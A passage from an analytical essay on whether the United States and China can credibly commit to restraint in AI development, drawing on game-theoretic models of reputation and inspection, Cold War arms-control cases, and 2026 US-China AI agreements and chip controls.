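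On this view, if a state broke a fishing agreement, other states would learn almost nothing about whether it would honour a pact on AI. They would learn more if it broke an arms agreement, because the same military pressures could also affect an AI pact. A good record is also limited evidence, because the temptation to cheat on an AI pact would be greatest just before a breakthrough, and no state has faced that temptation under an earlier agreement. Downs and Jones describe a model by the economist Joel Sobel in which a player builds a good reputation while the stakes are low, then exploits it when they are high.

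They expect new states to take particular care of their reputations, because potential partners have little else to judge them by and will test them with modest agreements first. By the same reasoning, early AI agreements could matter a lot, since they would be the only directly relevant record. Sharing incident reports for a year would show that a government can keep a small promise about AI, but not what it would do with a decisive strategic advantage within reach.

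### What other countries can see and do

A rival can read the safety rules that a government publishes and test the models that its companies release. It cannot easily see how those companies use their newest models internally, or what the armed forces are building. Patell and Guest point out that a rival would have to verify both that America's known AI systems are as harmless as the United States says and that it has no dangerous hidden ones. Checking for hidden systems might mean tracking large amounts of computing power inside the United States to rule out secret data centres.

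A government that cancels a dangerous secret project gets no credit, because outsiders can't distinguish a cancelled project from a hidden one. If it continues, it keeps its reputation until someone exposes the project. Suppose a state gains 2 points from a secret round of racing and would lose 10 points' worth of cooperation if exposed. Reputation deters it only if the chance of exposure is above 20%. The rival's spies might discover the project, but if the rival stays silent to protect its sources, allies and neutral countries won't hear of it.

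Even if other countries hear of a breach, they may not respond strongly. An accident could harm every country, so they all have some reason to care. They could withhold minerals, chipmaking equipment or access to their markets, but many would also depend on the violator for AI or for protection. They also might not expect the violator to break its promises to them. Downs and Jones argue that Germany would not doubt American protection just because the United States had broken a promise it valued less. By that logic, a broken American promise to China would not alarm close allies much. Smaller countries would have more reason to worry, but they could do less to punish the violator.

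A group of countries could still impose sanctions to force the violator to comply. Downs and Jones distinguish this from reputation, because the sanctioning countries would be applying pressure rather than protecting themselves from an unreliable partner. Downs and Jones also expect sanctions to be less effective against larger states.

*Reputational Costs Beyond Treaty Exclusion* gives a reason to expect a heavier penalty, because other states may see a state that breaks a security commitment as threateningly unrestrained as well as unreliable. If so, a state caught racing in secret might face new alliances against it and faster AI programmes abroad, including in countries that had never signed an agreement with it.

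### When a state expects to stop needing its good name

All these penalties depend on the violator still needing other countries. Patell and Guest examine the case in which it may not. The restraint they discuss is a promise not to use powerful AI to threaten another country's survival, even if doing so would be easy. This differs from safety restraint, but a rival that believed the promise would have less to fear from losing an AI race and so less reason to cut corners to win. The AI could still be unsafe, however, and an accident could harm the rival even if the promise were kept.

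In this model, State A is about to gain a decisive advantage. It may be restrained or aggressive, and State B cannot tell which. After seeing what A does to reassure it, B decides whether to start a preventive war. Suppose a war would lower each side's payoff by 30, and that dominating B would be worth 100 to an aggressive A and nothing to a restrained one.

A public promise creates a penalty that A suffers only if it breaks its word. An aggressive A gains 100 by breaking the promise, so if it loses 20 in reputation, it still gains 80 overall. The penalty would have to be at least 100 to deter it. But if A became dominant, other countries might be unable to impose a penalty that large. Patell and Guest also doubt that American voters would punish a president for breaking a promise to an adversary, particularly if the United States gained from it.

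A can't prove its good intentions by making a large sacrifice in advance either, because an aggressive A would be willing to sacrifice more than a restrained one. A restrained A would give up as much as 30 to avoid the war. An aggressive A would give up as much as 130, because it would avoid the war and then get to dominate B.

A's past is also a weak guide, because dominance would remove the constraints under which A had behaved well. Its intentions may change too, either because new leaders take over or because power changes the current ones. Weisiger and Yarhi-Milo found that a reputation for irresolution outlasts the leader who backed down, which suggests observers judge states as well as individuals. Renshon, Dafoe and Huth found that a reputation attaches more to whoever has more influence over the decision. If AI policy depended mainly on the president, a cautious president's record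 would be of little use in predicting how the next one would behave.

Patell and Guest think that even a dominant United States would lose something by ruling as a tyrant instead of being an admired source of prosperity, but they doubt that this loss would be enough to make its promise believable. Reputation would matter more if B expected A's advantage to be temporary, because A would need other countries' trust again once the advantage ended.

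Reassurance is also easier if B is uncertain about what will happen. Suppose B would lose 100 from domination and 30 from war, so that it prefers war only if it thinks domination is more than 30% likely. If B sees a 50% chance that AI can provide a decisive advantage and an 80% chance that the United States would get it, B prefers war only if it also thinks the United States is more than 75% likely to use that advantage for domination. Even weak evidence of good intentions can therefore be worth providing, since lowering that last estimate from 80% to 70% would prevent the war.

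### How the United States could make its promises believable

Diplomacy is the easiest place to start. Through regular meetings, a rival can get some evidence of what American officials want and whether their aims are changing. Washington can find out whether others believe its assurances, and both sides can negotiate stronger ones. But private assurances are easy to make, whether or not they are sincere, and at best they are evidence of what the United States intends now, not of what it would do after it became dominant.

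Patell and Guest also suggest writing respect for other countries' sovereignty into model specifications, the documents that set out how developers want their AI systems to behave. A published specification commits the government to a position, and a public procedure for changing it would make a reversal easier to notice. But publishing a specification doesn't prove that the systems follow it. Developers can't yet make AI refuse forbidden requests reliably, and anyone with access to a model's weights can cheaply remove its refusals. A rival would have to check that nobody had altered the model and that the model would not help build a successor without the same limits.

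Controls built into AI chips might one day prevent systems from having certain dangerous capabilities. They could provide stronger evidence than a written rule, but may take several years to develop. They would also leave a loophole, because an AI with no obvious military skills could still do research that led to new weapons. Closing it might mean giving up much useful science.

Changes to American institutions could make a sudden decision to attack more difficult. The simplest is to appoint officials who have long records of caution about using force, although a rival may not know those records or trust them to last. The government could also monitor and audit any use of AI systems whose usual limits it had removed. These checks would make such a decision somewhat harder, but a determined government could override them.

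Secret weapons are a harder problem. The Pentagon keeps its most sensitive technology in Special Access Programs, and it can sometimes brief only a handful of members of Congress and staff about them. Patell and Guest propose ending this exception for weapons derived from AI. More members of Congress would then know about such weapons and could object to their use, but foreign governments still could not observe them directly. Announcing this change might also alarm rivals by suggesting that new weapons were coming.

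Congress could also require the president to consult it before using force. That would add a public obstacle to a first strike and make it harder for a president to break a promise of restraint. The wording would matter. One earlier bill covered combat operations that involved members of the armed forces and lasted more than a week, but an attack by AI-derived weapons might involve no soldiers and be over in hours. Congress would also have to tighten the rules on covert action, since a president can currently limit or delay what the intelligence committees learn.

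Patell and Guest expect none of these measures to be enough alone, though several together might reassure a rival that was already uncertain. For a rival convinced that the United States would dominate it, they consider more drastic ideas that would make the United States less able to attack or reduce what it would gain by attacking. One is to keep many American AI chips in a country that the United States has little control over. American developers could use the chips remotely, but the host could destroy them if the United States attacked its rival. The chips would have to be worth more than the gains from dominance, and the host would have to act before American forces could seize them.

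## What past and present rivalries show about restraint

Great powers have had to choose between restraint and racing before, though never with AGI in prospect. The choice turned out very differently across five cases from the rivalry between the United States and the Soviet Union. The table compares these cases on four questions.

| Case | Did anyone expect a lasting, decisive lead? | Could each side see the other's conduct? | What could it do in return? | Did restraint hold? |
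|---|---|---|---|---|
| Atomic monopoly, 1945–49 | Some Americans did | Soviet spies could; Americans mostly could not | Build its own bombs | It never began |
| Missile defence, 1972–2002 | Not in 1972, but Moscow feared one after 1983 | Yes, by satellite | Build more missiles | For 30 years |
| Biological weapons, from 1972 | No | Hardly at all | Very little | Only on the American side |
| Incidents at sea, from 1972 | No | Yes, at once | Harass the other's ships | Mostly |
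| Locks on nuclear weapons, 1960s | No | In part | Nothing was needed | Both sides fitted locks |

### The atomic monopoly

In June 1946, the American delegate Bernard Baruch proposed to the United Nations that an international authority should control all dangerous atomic work, starting with uranium mining. Under his plan, no great power could veto the punishment of a state that broke the rules, and the United States would give up its bombs only once the system was working. The Soviet Union wanted states to ban and destroy the bombs first and agree on controls later.

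Either order would have put the risk on one side. Under Baruch's plan, the Soviet Union would have stopped its own programme and opened its mines and factories to foreigners while the United States still had the bomb and could change its mind about giving it up. The inspectors' maps could have served as a list of targets. Under the Soviet plan, the United States would have disarmed without knowing whether the Soviet Union was building bombs in secret. The two governments never solved this commitment problem.

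American forecasts of when the Soviet Union would have its first atomic bomb ranged from a few years to about 20. In July 1949, the CIA still considered mid-1953 the most likely date, but the Soviet Union tested a bomb the following month. Soviet leaders knew much more about the American programme because they had spies inside it. The United States therefore overestimated how long its lead would last, and the Soviet Union saw no reason to accept being behind. The case supports the view that a large lead makes restraint hard to agree on, but not that such a lead ends the rivalry, because President Truman ordered work on the hydrogen bomb within months of the Soviet test.

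### A treaty that lasted 30 years

The Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty of May 1972 allowed each superpower only two small sites for shooting down incoming missiles, later cut to one. Neither side then knew how to build a defense that would work, and each could respond to a partial one by building more missiles, so both gave up little by accepting the limits. *The Purposes of Arms Control* (2018) distinguishes three reasons for negotiating (disarmament, stability and advantage) and argues that the Nixon administration combined them in these talks. The treaty is therefore not a pure case of two rivals giving something up for their common safety.

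In 1983, American intelligence spotted a large radar near Krasnoyarsk, in Siberia, that the treaty did not allow. The United States complained for years but stayed in the treaty, and in 1989 the Soviet government admitted the breach and agreed to dismantle the radar. The American response was much more forgiving than grim trigger, and it worked, partly because one radar could not change the balance of power.

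President Reagan's Strategic Defense Initiative was a harder test. He announced it in 1983 as research into a shield that would make nuclear missiles "impotent and obsolete", which would have given the United States a nearly decisive advantage. Soviet leaders refused to make deep cuts in nuclear weapons without limits on the programme, and the 1986 Reykjavik summit failed over this demand. In 1987 the Soviets dropped the condition for medium-range missiles, probably in part because their scientists had come to doubt that the shield would work. Fear of a decisive advantage had blocked a bargain that became possible once the fear eased, even though the research continued.

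The treaty ended without any cheating. The United States gave six months' notice, as the text allowed, and left in June 2002, saying that it needed defences against states such as North Korea. Russia was then too weak to do much. It abandoned another arms treaty the next day, and in 2018 President Putin presented new nuclear weapons as Russia's answer. Restraint ended once the expected response, which had been quick and serious, looked slow and mild.

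### Cheating without inspectors

The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 bans the development and stockpiling of germ weapons but does not provide for inspections. The United States had given up its programme in 1969. The Soviet Union signed the convention and then expanded its programme, employing tens of thousands of people, many of them in institutes disguised as civilian research centres. In 1979, anthrax leaked from a military laboratory in Sverdlovsk and killed more than 60 people. Soviet officials blamed tainted meat. Western governments were suspicious but had little solid evidence until a senior Soviet scientist defected to Britain in 1989.

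That delay alone would make most threats of punishment ineffective. In the formula for slow detection, 17 years of hidden cheating reduce even a yearly discount factor of 0.95 to about 0.42, below the threshold of 0.5 in the shared example.

But faster detection might not have been enough. American officials thought germ weapons added little to a nuclear arsenal, so a threat to start making them again would not have been very believable. Former Soviet officials later said they had assumed the Americans were cheating too. Secrecy also made the programme more dangerous, because a government that denied having the laboratory could not openly warn the people who lived near it, and a secret AI project would create the same problem.

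### Why states refuse inspectors

Arms control could in principle prevent such cheating by letting each side inspect the other. Coe and Vaynman (2019) argue in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* that states seldom allow this because inspections that would reveal cheating would also reveal military secrets.

In their model, State B could arm itself in secret, and State A could respond with war or with arms of its own. A numerical example shows how the two requirements for a deal are in tension. Suppose A and B divide a benefit worth 100 a round and both have a discount factor of 0.9, so the whole stream is worth 1,000. Each round of secret arming reduces B's payoff by 10 and has a 10% chance of producing a new weapon, which would let B demand a share worth 800 in total. A would rather fight at once, which on average leaves A with 700 and B with 200 and destroys the remaining 100. A deal would save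 that 100, and A could offer all of it to B, raising B's share to 300.

Under Coe and Vaynman's formula, B will keep such a deal only if A has at least a 43% chance of catching it in each round that it cheats. If spies and satellites can detect cheating that reliably, the deal doesn't need inspectors. If they can't, the deal requires B to open its bases to inspectors, and what they see there may help A win a war. Once that knowledge raises A's expected payoff from war above about 750, no division of the benefit can keep both states in the deal. B can foresee this, so it refuses to let the inspectors in.

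Coe and Vaynman find that if inspections did not risk exposing secrets, some level of inspection would always make a deal possible, however tempting it was to cheat. This result depends on their assumption that little can change between inspections. If each round of cheating in the example had a 15% chance of success, A would need a 75% chance of catching it to deter B. If the chance of success were 20%, even certain detection would come too late. AI inspections would run into this limit if a state could gain a decisive lead between them.

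Their historical evidence fits the theory well. Between the world wars, the great powers limited battleships, which took years to build and which spies could easily count. They could not agree on limits for aircraft or armies, because civilian factories and conscripts could switch to military use too easily. The Allies had shown in defeated Germany that close supervision could solve this problem, but Britain refused to accept it at home because its stocks of war material had run low, and inspectors would have shown France that Britain could give little of the help it promised.

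The same pattern appears in the Cold War. A proposed freeze on nuclear missiles failed in 1964, but a similar agreement succeeded in 1972, after satellites had made missile silos easy to count. Checking medium-range missiles on mobile launchers required inspectors. The first talks on these missiles, from 1980 to 1983, stalled over an American proposal to inspect almost any site at any time. The American government eventually realised that it could not accept such inspections itself. The treaty of 1987 allowed much narrower inspections. At one factory, a sensor showed whether a missile leaving the gate was of a banned type without revealing the design of the permitted ones.

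Inspection can also fail when the inspected state has no weapons programme to hide. Iraq had stopped its programmes by 1996, but Saddam Hussein still obstructed inspectors at his palaces and security offices, because the United States was trying to overthrow him and could use what the inspectors learned. American officials took his obstruction as evidence of hidden weapons. A government that refused to open its AI laboratories might likewise be protecting secrets unrelated to a race.

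### Cooperation that exposes few secrets

The other two cases avoided this trade-off. In the 1960s, American and Soviet warships shadowed one another at close range, aimed weapons and occasionally collided. In May 1972, the two navies agreed to keep clear of ships in formation, to stop simulating attacks and to signal their intentions. Officers met regularly to review complaints. Harassment became less common, though it never stopped, and the agreement survived the hostility of the early 1980s.

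The conditions were close to ideal for repeated play. Crews met constantly, both sides saw every collision, and either could retaliate the same day. No single encounter could bring a lasting advantage. The rules also needed no inspections, since everything they covered happened in the open.

In the early 1960s, the United States began fitting its nuclear weapons with permissive action links, locks that prevented anyone without a code from using the weapons. American officials described the idea publicly in 1962, partly because they hoped the Soviet Union would copy it. Soviet locks would protect Americans too, and explaining the principle did not reveal how to break the locks. The Soviet Union later had comparable controls, although it is hard to tell how much the American disclosure contributed.

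AI developers could share some safety methods for the same reason. But unlike a lock, which didn't make a bomb more powerful, a method that makes a model more reliable may also make it more useful, so sharing it could strengthen the rival.

The rules at sea and the locks did not slow the growth of either side's navy or arsenal. These cases show that rivals can work together to reduce the risk of accidents while they compete, which is easier than safety restraint that requires them to slow down.

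### What five cases can support

Five chosen cases cannot show how often restraint works. The cases also overlap, since all five involve the same two states, which signed the three 1972 agreements within seven weeks, during détente. Good political relations may explain part of what looks like the effect of good monitoring. But good relations were not enough, because Soviet scientists violated the biological weapons convention on a huge scale even though it was signed in those same weeks.

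The superpowers may also have had motives that the models leave out. Cameron (2020), in *What History Can Teach*, argues that they pursued Cold War arms control partly for stability and partly to contain challenges to their joint dominance, which they feared might lead to war between them. If so, some of the restraint came from a shared interest in restraining other countries. The United States and China might have a similar interest in keeping dangerous AI from terrorists or smaller states, but that would not by itself make them slow their own AI work.

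Only two of the cases, the atomic monopoly and the missile shield, involve a possible decisive lead. The monopoly turned out to be short and the shield never worked, so these cases can show that the prospect of such a lead obstructs agreement, but not what a state does once it has one.

Unlike most arms control, which limits quantities such as missiles, launchers or tons of warship, AI safety restraint concerns safety margins, such as how long a developer tests a model before using it or how much risk of losing control it accepts. An inspector can count silos, but two honest inspectors could disagree about whether three months of testing was enough. A limit on computing power would be easier to check, although computing power is only an indirect measure of danger.

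### Can anyone inspect AI?

In the collection by Kreps and colleagues, Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe apply the same trade-off to AGI and are pessimistic. They place AI in a "dead zone" for arms control, where military and civilian uses look almost the same and run through the whole economy. Nuclear inspectors could visit a power plant without learning much about a country's other forces, but inspectors of AI models might need to see algorithms, training data and plans for using the systems, which would expose commercial and military secrets. Vaynman and Volpe therefore reject proposals for an AI version of the International Atomic Energy Agency, the agency on which Stafford and Trager model their pact.

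One proposal is for leading states and companies to form a cartel that would make military AI easy to recognise. Its members could put digital watermarks in military systems, run them on separate hardware and require them to produce explanations that an auditor could follow. States outside the cartel would have to adopt the same rules to get its technology. The Cold War offers a precedent. Early long-range missiles and space rockets looked alike, but by the 1970s observers could tell them apart because the superpowers kept their missiles in hardened underground silos and their space rockets above ground. They built the silos to protect the missiles, and easier monitoring was a by-product.

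This plan would help governments count weapons, but it wouldn't make the most capable civilian models safer. A company could lose control of a system that had no military use. The plan also assumes no state will get far enough ahead to reshape the world before others catch up, and that breakthroughs will be fairly public because companies want customers. If the first assumption is wrong, the cartel faces the same last-round problem as any other agreement. The second is already doubtful, given how long companies use their newest models internally before releasing them.

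Vaynman and Volpe may be too pessimistic about computing power. They doubt that one dominant state could impose rules, because AI lacks the choke points of technologies that need rare materials or specialised factories. Yet the most advanced chips come from a few specialised factories, and large data centres, like battleships, are harder to hide than algorithms because of the buildings and electricity they need. Counting chips would not reveal what a data centre was doing, though, and better algorithms would weaken any fixed limit on computing power over time. A device that reported only whether a training run exceeded an agreed size could serve the same purpose as the sensor at the missile factory, but both governments would have to trust it.

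### What Washington and Beijing have agreed

The United States and China have so far agreed mainly on steps that need no inspection. In November 2024, President Biden and President Xi affirmed in Lima that humans should keep control of the decision to use nuclear weapons. The statement included no way to check compliance, but it needed little checking because neither leader had much to gain by handing that decision to a machine.

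Trump and Xi went further in Shenzhen in November 2026. According to Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, as AsiaOne reported, they agreed that humans should take part in any military decision involving AI and that no major operation should begin without human involvement. This promise is harder to keep because a drone that waits for human approval may lose to one that doesn't. Outsiders also can't easily tell whether a person approved an attack or merely watched it, and the word "major" is open to interpretation.

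Two months earlier, at their Washington summit, the leaders had set up a regular dialogue on AI and a channel for reporting incidents. *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety* (Lim and Kok, 2026) describes the original proposal as a notification system for incidents that threaten national security. Berkowitz (2026) pointed out in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that it remained unclear which incidents would count and what each side would tell the other. The White House said both sides had agreed to call the technology "super intelligence", but the Chinese text quoted in *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) calls it AI throughout. This difference is harmless here, but in an agreement with penalties, differences between two versions of the text could lead to the kind of dispute over what counts as defection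 that Oye warned about.

The reporting channel resembles the agreement on incidents at sea. But both crews witness a collision between ships, whereas an AI system can go wrong inside one country without the other finding out. A government that reports such an incident reveals a weakness in its own systems, so it has a reason to stay silent. The channel may also close when the two countries most need it. China suspended several military contacts in 2022 after the Speaker of the US House of Representatives visited Taiwan, and suspended arms-control talks in 2024 over American arms sales to Taiwan.

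The two governments also expect to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). This exchange is closer to the disclosure of nuclear locks, since each country benefits if the other tests its models better. It would reveal little as long as they share methods but not results.

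China's public position is more favourable to joint rules than America's. In the Chinese account of the September talks, reported in *‘Always under human control’* (Stan, 2026), Xi said that the two countries could work together to prevent the misuse of AI. But preventing misuse is different from slowing down, and none of these agreements limits how fast either country develops AI. CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) reported that the September summit brought no major breakthroughs, although analysts valued the working groups it created as a way to keep disputes from escalating. Regular meetings of this kind give both governments more to lose from a breach, but they don't commit either government to holding back.

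### Calls for pacing and tighter chip controls

Calls to slow AI development have come mostly from the people who build AI. In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for pacing frontier AI development so that safety research and institutions could catch up. Fudenberg and Koh record that Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Elon Musk soon expressed support. More than 1,300 computer scientists signed an open letter asking the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools needed for pacing. Critics replied that government intervention might mainly protect the leading companies from competition.

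These statements are some evidence that the leading American developers would prefer joint restraint to a race, but weaker evidence that any company would slow down first. The US government has not adopted the idea of joint restraint. The Straits Times reported that at the September summit, Trump was reluctant to add new guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership.

Three days before Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen, the US Commerce Department tightened its chip controls by restricting Chinese companies' use of advanced chips in overseas data centres. Analysts in CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce* (2026) list these curbs among the things that could test the détente.

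Chip controls could support reciprocity if Washington offered to relax them in return for verifiable restraint. A penalty that stays in place whatever China does gives Beijing no reason to hold back. Bessent's comments after Shenzhen suggest that the controls are closer to such a penalty. He said American laboratories needed to keep their lead as the best defence against dangerous Chinese models, and he presented the controls as part of a firm policy on chips. An offer to relax them may also be losing its value. China can buy Nvidia's H200, an older chip, under licence, but Bessent said it had ordered few while it built up its own industry, which he thought was probably many years behind. If that industry catches up, the United States will have less to offer.

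Britain has proposed bringing in other countries. *We need to draw a line in the sand* (UK Prime Minister's Office, November 2026) sets out Andy Burnham's plan to use Britain's 2027 presidency of the G20 group of large economies to seek a "Manchester Compact". It would cover human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks and beneficial use. American support is doubtful because Trump had rejected global regulation of AI in Shenzhen 11 days earlier.

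The independent checks may be the most useful part for two rivals. Coe and Vaynman suggest that a third party could ease the conflict between inspection and secrecy by reporting only whether a state was complying. Both governments would have to believe that the inspectors were impartial and could keep secrets. Saddam Hussein had good reason to doubt this after the CIA placed its own people in the inspection teams sent to Iraq.
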